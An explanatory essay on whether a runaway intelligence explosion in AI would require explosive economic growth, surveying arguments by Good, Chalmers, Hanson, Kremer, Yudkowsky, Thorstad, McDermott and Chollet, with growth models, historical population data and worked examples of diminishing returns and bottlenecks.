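# Whether explosive growth in machine intelligence requires explosive growth in wealth and resources

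## What the question asks

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, each round coming faster than the last. An economic explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of growth in an economy's annual output, far beyond past rates. The question is whether an intelligence explosion could happen without an economic one. Writers on the future of AI often discuss the two together, and some treat them as a single event. If better algorithms alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, it might happen inside a few data centres, with roughly the chips, electricity and money that AI companies already have. If each round of improvement needs much more of all three, the economy will eventually have to grow explosively too, and people outside the industry would find the process much easier to see coming.

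### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

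Good had given an earlier version that paid more attention to expense. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one to match the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected the cost to be high, because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, but thought the price worth paying. His request combines two goals that later writers separate, getting more thinking out of the same resources and building a larger machine that needs more of them. Good wanted both and had no reason to say which the explosion would depend on.

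The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out as premises and a conclusion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, lies at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human lies beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

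1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers chose generous time limits, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He also qualified every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines.

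The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent ones. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software has the same limitation, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning seems to be extendible, because whoever builds a human-level system with it can probably then improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Running it for longer uses more computing power, which the definition of an extendible method does not take into account.

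Chalmers calls the assumption behind the step from AI+ to AI++ the proportionality thesis, and considers it the most crucial in the argument. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers notes that the thesis might fail because returns diminish. If a 10 percent gain yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, machines would keep improving but never get more than about 21 percent above the starting point. The thesis might also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious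 of these structural worries. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, such as the difference between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person, but this example does not measure the returns.

Chalmers gives resources only a few sentences. He counts a shortage of them among the "situational defeaters", unfavourable circumstances that keep a system from doing what it otherwise could. He grants that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop for lack of resources such as energy. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, expects those systems to find new ways of exploiting energy, and adds that something similar applies to money. In a footnote he concedes that the line between a capacity that circumstances block and one that is absent is blurry, and that resource limits might fall on either side.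 Much of the later dispute concerns that line. Suppose a machine can describe a better successor, but building it would take a hundred times as many chips as exist. One could say that the machine has the capacity to improve on itself and lacks only the chips, or that it does not have the capacity.

### Kinds of growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of arguments like these, divides any singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity's growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will bring a discontinuity in human history. The paper takes intelligence as the quantity. An economic explosion concerns output, and intelligence and output need not accelerate together or in the same way.

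Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount each year, exponential when it gains the same percentage each year, and superexponential when that percentage rises. In the table, each kind of growth starts at 100 and adds 10 in the first year. In the last column, the growth rate rises by ten percentage points a year.

| Year | Linear (+10 a year) | Exponential (+10% a year) | Superexponential (+10%, +20%, +30% ...) |
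|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 240 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 |

The columns are still close after two years, so an observer with a short, noisy data series could easily mistake one kind of growth for another.

Some superexponential curves reach infinity by a definite date. Chalmers quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that AI systems running on the latest computers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so computing speed in the model goes to infinity by then. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion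 and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a system can think faster without being more intelligent.

Such curves can come from a simple equation in which the capability of AI systems, *A*, improves at a rate of *k* × *A*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and *p* expresses how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. With *p* = 0 growth is linear, with *p* = 1 it is exponential, and with any *p* above 1 the curve reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this popular equation omits cases in between, where growth is superexponential but the curve never becomes vertical. One example is the sequence 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, in which the number of zeros doubles each time. The paper also shows that a vertical curve requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. If a round always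 takes at least, say, a month, capability may still grow superexponentially, but it will not reach infinity in finite time. According to the paper, probably no one in the field expects real infinities, and it treats the equations as descriptions of a stretch of rapid growth that something eventually stops.

"Explosive" has no settled meaning in this literature. In 1962, Good used it for scientific progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* sets a numerical threshold of more than 30 percent annual growth in gross world product (the output of all countries together). For comparison, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. At 2 percent a quantity doubles in 35 years, and at 30 percent in a little over two and a half. Other papers, including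 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, use the word to mean superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. An economy can meet one of these last two definitions without meeting the other. Steady growth of 35 percent a year would pass Open Philanthropy's threshold, but it would be exponential, not superexponential. If the growth rate instead started at 2 percent and rose by half each year, to 3 percent and then 4.5, growth would be superexponential from the start but would not pass 30 percent until the eighth year.

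### Output, wealth, capital and compute

Output is a flow, the value of the goods and services that an economy produces over a period, usually a year. Wealth is a stock, the value of everything people own at a given moment. Capital is the part of wealth used to produce other things. For a bakery, the year's bread is output, the oven is capital, and the owner's wealth includes the oven, the building and the money in the bank. Wealth can jump without any change in output, as when share prices rise because investors decide that AI companies will earn more in future.

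Compute is computing power, which AI companies use to train and run models and to test research ideas. It requires capital, in the form of chips and the data centres that house them, and a steady supply of electricity. Because chips last for years, the stock of compute can grow even in an economy that does not. If a country makes a million chips a year and none wear out, it has a million after one year and three million after three, so its stock grows linearly while its annual output stays flat.

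Machine intelligence need not rise and fall with the amount of compute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes recent models in which the amount of AI labour is the quantity of compute multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and an AI system needs 10 of them to do one researcher's work. The company can then do the work of 100 researchers. If a better algorithm cuts the need to 5 units, the company can do the work of 200, as if it had bought another 1,000 units of compute. The paper cautions that these models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because they count how many workers of a given ability the chips can support and leave out any gain in how clever each worker is.

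### Four meanings of "requires"

The statement that an intelligence explosion requires an economic explosion can carry at least four different claims.

The claim may be that the two explosions are the same process. If what people call intelligence is really the ability of a whole economy to solve problems, using its tools, firms and division of labour, then economic growth is already growth in intelligence, and neither can come before the other.

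The claim may be that machine intelligence cannot grow explosively unless its inputs, such as chips, power and money, do too. One could test this by holding those inputs roughly fixed and seeing whether AI systems kept improving at a rising rate or gradually stopped improving.

The claim may be that an intelligence explosion would lead to an economic explosion. Testing that means letting machine intelligence improve and then seeing what happens to output.

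Or it may mean only that some working economy has to exist, since somebody has to make the chips, run the power stations and repair the cooling systems.

The claim that an intelligence explosion requires an economic explosion is easy to confuse with the claim that it causes one, because both rule out an intelligence explosion without an economic explosion. Someone who had only seen fires with both oxygen and smoke could not tell from that alone which one a fire needs. Similarly, a forecast that machine intelligence and output will grow explosively together is no evidence that the growth in output makes the growth in intelligence possible. To establish that, one has to know which comes first, or what would happen if one of them stopped.

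The background claim is close to trivial. A data centre that loses its power supply stops computing, and no author in this debate disputes this. But a data centre can need a power supply without needing one that grows. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review article on economic models of AI, reports that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. At that rate, a training run that occupied 900 chips needs 300 a year later and 100 the year after that. The same chips can therefore do more each year with the same power supply, so the background claim does not imply the input claim. The input claim could still be true, because researchers found the better algorithms behind this fall while their own stock of chips was growing fast, and they may have needed the extra chips to find them.

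The consequence claim can also be true while the input claim is false. Suppose an AI company buys no new chips for two years, but its systems repeatedly improve their own training methods until they far exceed human ability. Meanwhile, the economy keeps growing at its usual 2 percent. The systems then design cheap robots, which build factories that build more robots. The resulting economic explosion contributed nothing to the intelligence explosion because it came afterward.

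The consequence claim also needs its own support. Chalmers notes that improving a self-amplifying ability, such as programming skill, improves other abilities only to the extent that they are correlated with it. The ability to produce goods cheaply is one of those other abilities. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself. Automating research and development, so that machines can improve themselves, would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. This implies that an economic explosion could occur if machines copied themselves without getting any smarter, but might not occur if they got smarter without taking over physical production.

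### Growth and reallocation

The input claim is also ambiguous about whose resources have to grow. The resources devoted to AI can increase because the economy produces more in total, or because people reallocate existing resources from other uses. For example, a power company might sell a data centre electricity that it used to sell to an aluminium smelter, or an AI company might move chips from answering customers to research. Neither change requires the economy as a whole to grow.

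World Commerce Review, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. World output grew by a few percent a year over the same period. Compute grew this fast because companies spent much more on AI chips and because each unit of computing power became cheaper. So the resources going into AI can grow very rapidly without an economic explosion, at least for some years.

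Reallocation has a limit, however. If AI takes 1 percent of an economy's output and its share doubles every year, it reaches 64 percent after six years, and a seventh doubling would exceed total output. Long before then, AI would be competing for resources with food, housing and health care. Once AI's share can no longer rise, spending on it can grow only as fast as the economy. The claim that an intelligence explosion needs explosively growing resources may therefore mean that it needs a larger share of existing output for a few years, or that it needs total output to grow. Which of these it needs depends on how long it lasts, since reallocation could sustain an explosion that ended within three years but not one that took thirty.

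Writers on the question fall into four broad camps. The first holds that intelligence and output grow as one process. The economist Robin Hanson put this view to Chalmers in a reply to his paper, and it fits the observation in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that a larger economy lets its members explore more innovations. The second camp accepts that intelligence and output are distinct but holds that smarter machines need ever more chips, power and experiments, so growth in intelligence requires growth in resources. The third believes in a software-only explosion, driven by better algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware. Its members start from what Yudkowsky calls cognitive reinvestment, the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence, and base their case on the returns to software research, usually written *r*. The fourth expects machine intelligence to soar while measured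 output grows at roughly its ordinary pace, because the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold production back or because the statistics miss much of the gain.

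## The view that intelligence and output grow as one process

In his reply to Chalmers, Robin Hanson agrees that civilisation will probably have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but he thinks this follows from extending a very old trend and needs no premises about machines that design machines. People have always accumulated useful innovations, at first in their genes and later in their culture and surroundings, and humanity can now collectively do far more of almost any task than it once could. Many of those tasks are mental, such as calculating, inferring and summarising. Hanson calls something intelligent if it does well across a wide range of mental tasks, and he applies the word to teams, cities and nations as well as to people and machines. In this sense, civilisation has been getting more intelligent for as long as it has been getting more productive.

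Chalmers had said that an intelligence explosion might bring a cure for every known disease, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances. Hanson measures intelligence at the level of the whole civilisation because, in his view, such results depend on its total capacity. No isolated mind can deliver them, since curing a disease, for example, takes laboratories, instrument makers, factories and patients willing to join trials, as well as someone with a good idea. Hanson also answers Chalmers's comparison with a mouse by arguing that, for many mental tasks, people today are already as far beyond their ancestors of 100,000 years ago as those ancestors were beyond a mouse.

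If he is right, an intelligence explosion could not happen without an economic one, because intelligence and output grow as a single process.

### Hanson's eras of growth

Hanson bases his forecast on how fast this capacity grew in the past, using population and output as proxies. Over roughly a million years of foraging, the human population grew from about ten thousand to ten million, doubling about every 100,000 years. Farming populations doubled much faster, and the industrial economy faster still. His article in IEEE Spectrum gives somewhat different figures.

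| Era | Doubling time, reply to Chalmers | Doubling time, IEEE Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 100,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | about 1,000 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 15 years |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | a few months or less | a week to a month |

Hanson writes in the reply that growth sped up about a hundredfold from foraging to farming and nearly seventyfold from farming to industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to two or three months. Because the industrial era already seems to have had more doublings than either earlier era, Hanson expects any new era to begin within a century or so.

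The forecast is loose because it rests on two past transitions. The magazine article assumes a speed-up of between 60 and 250 times, which would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months, not a week to a month. A range of a week to a month fits better with an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports from Hanson's statistical fit to the same history.

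A more serious weakness in the data is that the output series for the distant past is partly derived from population figures. Hanson (2000) explains that his series for world output comes from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had no direct figures for most of the past. De Long noticed that population growth rose linearly with output per person between roughly 1850 and 1950, and he used this relation to estimate the missing output. The population figures come largely from a 1978 compilation by McEvedy and Jones. The main alternative, Angus Maddison's dataset, is not independent because it draws heavily on the same compilation for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

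None of these series measures intelligence, and data on output are scarce for most of history, so there is little basis for calculating a correlation between the two. Population seems to have grown faster after each transition between eras, but this is evidence that intelligence rose in step with output only if population counts as a measure of intelligence.

### Kremer's loop of people, ideas and output

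There is a good argument for counting people, because people have ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a model of the last million years. He starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one without using it up. Inventing the plough costs the same whether a hundred farmers adopt it or a million. He then adds Malthus's assumption that technology limits how many people the land can support. The simplest version has four steps:

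1. Output depends on technology *A*, population *p* and land *T*, through the equation *Y* = *A* × *p*^α × *T*^(1−α). Because α is less than 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.
2. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so income keeps returning to that level. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones. If α is two-thirds, doubling *A* allows the same land to support eight times as many people at the old income.
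3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. A population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, so technology grows at a rate of *g* × *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person.
4. Putting these together, population grows at a rate of *g* × *p* / (1 − α). When population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too.

Income per person stays constant in this version, so output rises in proportion to population. Knowledge, population and output accelerate together, on a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. In 1960 three engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted such a curve to world population and concluded, presumably in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

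Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people is associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The last column of the table below applies the 0.52-point ratio to a few of his data points.

| Period beginning | World population | Actual growth per year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
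|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.09% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that, around 10,000 BC, cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the five regions had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order at random. Size may not be the whole explanation,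 because a larger landmass also offers more plants and animals to domesticate. Still, the result supports Hanson's emphasis on the whole society, and it does not require individual Tasmanians to have been less intelligent than Europeans.

Kremer also considers whether knowledge could have accelerated on its own, with old ideas making new ones easier to find regardless of population. To fit the population record, a doubling of technology would have had to raise technology's growth rate about eightfold. Technology doubled after the Second World War, but no such acceleration followed. Kremer concludes that the speed of technological change must rise at least roughly in proportion to population. This is the best historical evidence for the view that intelligence and output grow as one process, because it suggests that thinking did not accelerate separately from the production that fed the people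 doing it.

But Hanson and Kremer disagree about the shape of the curve. In Kremer's model the growth rate rises continuously with population, whereas Hanson sees long periods of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. Sandberg reports that a smooth curve of Kremer's type fitted Hanson's output series worse than a combination of steady growth modes. Since Hanson and Kremer rely on much the same population estimates, the data may be too rough to show which is right.

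Kremer's loop has also stopped working. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to income, so incomes start to rise as technology speeds up. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children, and population growth slows while output per person keeps growing. Output can therefore grow without a matching rise in the number of minds, and since the 1960s it has begun to. No one in the model becomes more intelligent, either. Kremer assumes that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population size, and the explosion comes from having more people.

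### Hanson's model of minds as capital

Machines could restart the loop, because a company that profits from one machine worker can buy another. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled an economy where this becomes possible. Its output depends on general technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years.

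While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise as the economy grows. Eventually computer prices fall far enough for a machine worker to earn back its cost. Investors then build machine workers until another one brings the same return as another ordinary computer. From that point labour is a form of capital, and investors can add workers by buying more hardware.

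Hanson chose parameters he considered conservative, including 1.5 percent annual growth in the human population and 1 percent in general technology. With these values, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine workers are introduced, doubling every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months.

The jump in growth comes from computers' greater weight in production and a stronger effect from reinvestment. In the model, falling computer prices add to growth in proportion to computers' weight in production. If prices halve every two years, they fall continuously at about 35 percent a year. With ordinary computers at a weight of 0.02, this adds 0.7 percentage points to growth. Once machines take over labour's weight of 0.25, their total weight is 0.27 and the same fall in prices adds more than 9 points. Reinvestment then multiplies all contributions to growth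 by more than four, compared with about two before, because the slow growth of the human workforce no longer holds back capital growth.

The result depends on how much work machines take over. If work that only humans can do keeps a weight of 0.05, perhaps because customers value being served by a person, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, machines need to take over only about a twenty-fifth of labour's weight before steady growth becomes impossible and the growth rate keeps rising. Hanson did not rely on this variant. His main model assumes investors can build machine workers instantly, though he examined limits on investment in a separate analysis in 1998.

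Hanson cited his own projection of past trends to show that such growth rates were not absurd. Its median forecast, which he called very uncertain, was that the world economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025, but there was no sign of this by late 2026.

Hanson's model supports the idea that an economy full of machine minds would grow explosively, but its machines never become more intelligent. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that his forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence increases, and that machines able to do most mental tasks as well as people would be enough. The machines in the main model also do not make computers cheaper. Hanson assumes that computer prices fall, which raises both the number of machine minds and the growth of output. Intelligence, counted as the number of minds, therefore rises with output largely because falling computer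 prices drive both.

### Where intelligence and output separate

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, insists that Good's thesis differs from a general economic or technological speed-up. He points out that Hanson's growth model contains no agent smarter than any existing human, so it cannot address whether such an agent could invent a still smarter one. He also doubts that past growth is much evidence on this question. Agriculture, science and computers all produced large gains, but people could not use those gains to get bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking. An AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

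Hanson could answer that people have long been improving how they think, through writing, schools, firms and computers. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), a podcast with Richard Hanania, he counts firms as superintelligences that already exist and improve only slowly. The disagreement is over whether the brain is a special component. If it is one part among thousands, improving it soon brings diminishing returns, as improving any one part of a tractor does, but if it designs all the other parts, improving it may have effects that improving schools never had. There is no recorded case of people redesigning the brain, so history cannot settle the disagreement. Sandberg likewise treats accelerating change and an intelligence explosion as separate ideas, and thinks historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion.

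Hanson himself can describe intelligence growing explosively without output doing the same. Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that describes a "local" intelligence explosion. A small team and its AI system begin with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big innovation in the system's software architecture. Hanson doubts that this will happen. But if intelligence and output were literally the same thing, the scenario would be a contradiction, and there would be no need to argue that it is unlikely.

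More ordinary cases support the same conclusion. Suppose a society in Kremer's model discovers empty land and doubles its territory. With α at two-thirds, the same people immediately produce about 26 percent more, though nobody has had a new idea or become better at solving problems. Over the following generations the extra food supports more people, who have more ideas, so knowledge eventually grows faster too. The new land thus raises output first and intelligence, in Hanson's broad sense, only later, which could not happen if the two were identical.

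A better algorithm increases machine intelligence before it increases output. Yudkowsky notes that chess programs have recently improved much faster than the hardware they run on, especially since programmers began to publish the code openly. A program that plays better on the same computer is immediately more capable, but output rises only if someone uses it to produce something of value. A company that keeps a new algorithm secret for a year may have a far more capable machine while its sales stay the same.

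In prehistory, human intelligence and output growth were separated for much longer. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* observes that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and that technology barely advanced for almost all of that time. Even on the controversial view that modern brains are only 40,000 years old, tens of thousands of years passed with very little progress. Brains much like ours were evidently not enough to produce fast growth. This supports Hanson against anyone who thinks that individual intelligence drives history by itself, but it also means that individual intelligence and output growth are different things.

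Together these cases show that growth in intelligence, in any ordinary sense of the word, and growth in output are not the same process. Kremer's model and his comparison of isolated regions make a good case that more minds and more output once reinforced each other. But a causal loop like this can break at any of its links, and this one broke when richer people began to have fewer children.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

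A defender of the one-process view can still reply that these cases define intelligence too narrowly. Economists sometimes start from a broader definition. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, for example, cites a definition of AI as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If the agent is an entire economy and its goals are whatever its members will pay for, then its output measures how far it achieves those goals. Intelligence and output are then the same quantity, so one cannot grow without the other.

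This definition makes the claim trivially true, because "an intelligence explosion requires an economic explosion" now means that an economic explosion requires an economic explosion. It also implies, oddly, that a country that discovers oil becomes more intelligent on the day it starts pumping, and that one that loses a harbour in an earthquake becomes less intelligent. The definition leaves open the original question of whether the machines inside the economy could become explosively better at mental tasks while the rest of it grew as usual.

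Hanson does not go quite this far, because he speaks of a civilisation's capacity, which is not the same as its output. In a recession factories stand idle and output falls, but people still know how to run them. Other economic-sounding definitions separate intelligence from output more sharply. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who equates intelligence with making the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. By that standard, an economy that doubles its output by doubling its land, workers and machines has not become more intelligent.

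Hanson also makes a claim that does not depend on definitions. In IEEE Spectrum, he argues that most innovation consists of small gains, that most of these come from people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories, and that things improve more when more people use them. If this holds for AI, a system used only in the laboratory will improve slowly, however intelligent it already is, and rapid progress will depend on AI spreading through a large part of the economy.

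## The view that smarter machines must be paid for with more resources

One can accept that machine intelligence and economic output are different things and still think that machines will not keep getting smarter at a rising rate unless the economy also grows at a rising rate. The case for this combines points that several authors make separately:

1. A method of building AI stays extendible only while someone can supply its inputs.
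2. Each further gain in ability takes more inputs than the last.
3. These inputs, such as chips, energy, experiments, data from real use and the products of specialised suppliers, come from the wider economy.
4. So machine intelligence can keep accelerating only if the economy accelerates too.

### Extendible methods and their inputs

A common way to improve a machine learning system is to train a larger model on more data. This requires extra chips, but is easy for a company that can buy them. A company may be able to increase its number of chips tenfold three or four times before there are no more to buy.

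Chalmers answers this objection in his 2012 reply to commentators, though he was responding to a different critic. He explains that he needs extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+, and that "small finite extendibility is enough". If a company can extend its method three times before running out of chips, and the third system is more intelligent than any human, the method meets his requirement. That system might then find another method that uses fewer chips.

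The later step, from AI+ to AI++, rests on the proportionality thesis and does not mention extendible methods. The first premise still applies in a slightly different form, because even if a machine can design a better successor, somebody must be able to build it. Chalmers sets a minimum gain in intelligence for each generation but no maximum cost, so his machines could gain the same amount every time while the cost of each gain doubled.

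The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought, for mathematical reasons, that smarter machines would need prohibitive amounts of resources. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find. Checking that a delivery route through 50 towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres only requires adding up the distances. Finding such a route can take far longer, and with the best known methods that guarantee an answer, each extra town roughly doubles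 the work in the worst case. If being more intelligent meant solving ever larger problems of this kind, each extra town would require about twice as many chips, and a fixed stock would soon be too small.

But an intelligence explosion does not require this. McDermott's formal version of an extendible method requires the program at each step to solve every problem in a certain class in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). People are intelligent without being able to do that. A delivery company can use a route 2 percent longer than the best one, and a program that finds such routes more often than its predecessor is an improvement. McDermott's objection therefore does not prove that AI systems cannot keep improving. It does show one way resource needs could rise, and they probably would for tasks that need exact answers to such problems.

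### The rising cost of each gain

Most of the evidence that gains get more expensive comes from the history of research. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later one takes longer to catch. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty to less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

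Thorstad's example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting vastly more labour and capital into research. An eighteen-fold increase in these inputs over 43 years is about 7 percent a year. That is faster than the world economy usually grows, so chip research took a rising share of resources, but it is far from an economic explosion. The extra research also only kept the doubling time steady, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it to shrink.

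Thorstad accepts that AI researchers might avoid one cause of falling productivity, the growing amount that a person has to learn before contributing anything new. He thinks the main cause would remain, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. He also doubts the one example that Chalmers offers for the proportionality thesis, the gap between Turing and an average person. Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made. And many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

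The best reply is that a better algorithm lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, who then look for the next algorithm. Progress can accelerate even as productivity per researcher falls, if the number of researchers rises fast enough, and Thorstad himself notes that some models used to argue for an explosion already include diminishing returns. In his semiconductor figures, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over 43 years, while research effort had to double only about four times. Had each doubling of transistors also doubled the research effort, progress would have sped up despite the eighteen-fold fall in productivity. Whether research on algorithms yields as much as research on chips did is an empirical question about *r*, the returns to software research. The reply also accounts for only the researchers' thinking, not the chips on which they test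 their ideas.

Thorstad's second kind of evidence concerns what extra computing power achieves. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In every case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

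These findings depend on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time. We can't tell from any scale which of these is growth in "intelligence". The second premise doesn't depend on the answer, though, because it requires only that the next useful gain take more chips than the last one, as it did in Thompson's five fields. But the figures record the resources people used to get the best results of the day, not the least they could have used. Better software keeps reducing the resources needed for any given level of performance, which works against the rise.

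### Bottlenecks in the wider economy

Thorstad argues that even if thinking needed almost no resources, a bottleneck in one other input could be enough to hold the process up. If a job takes ten hours and machines cut nine of them to almost nothing, the last hour still remains, so the job gets done at most ten times faster, however clever the machines are. Making better hardware involves mining, building factories, installing equipment and generating electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

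François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning software Keras, made a more sweeping version of this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He holds that intelligence is always part of a larger system of bodies, tools, language and culture, so improving the brain alone would do no more for intelligence than a faster conveyor belt does for a factory whose other machines stay the same. "Software is just one cog in a bigger process", he writes, and when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long period, and thinks a single AI system will be no more able than a single person to build something smarter than itself. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks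 from advanced AI, quotes much of the essay and answers it point by point.

Like Hanson, Chollet thinks that what an individual can do depends on other people's tools as well as its own mind. Each generation of these tools helps produce the next, so in a sense they have been improving themselves for centuries. People who stress this see human thinking as one of many parts of this system, and do not expect an explosion when machines take it over. They add that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades without causing explosive growth. This last point is weak, because people still had to do all the thinking that computers could not, and that may have limited how fast the economy grew.

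MIRI answers that Chollet's argument would also have applied to our ancestors. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, but human brains still greatly expanded what humans could do. MIRI's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Go is a favourable case because the program has the exact rules and learns who won at the end of every game. But a system designing a better chip or training method has to run experiments to find out whether it has succeeded.

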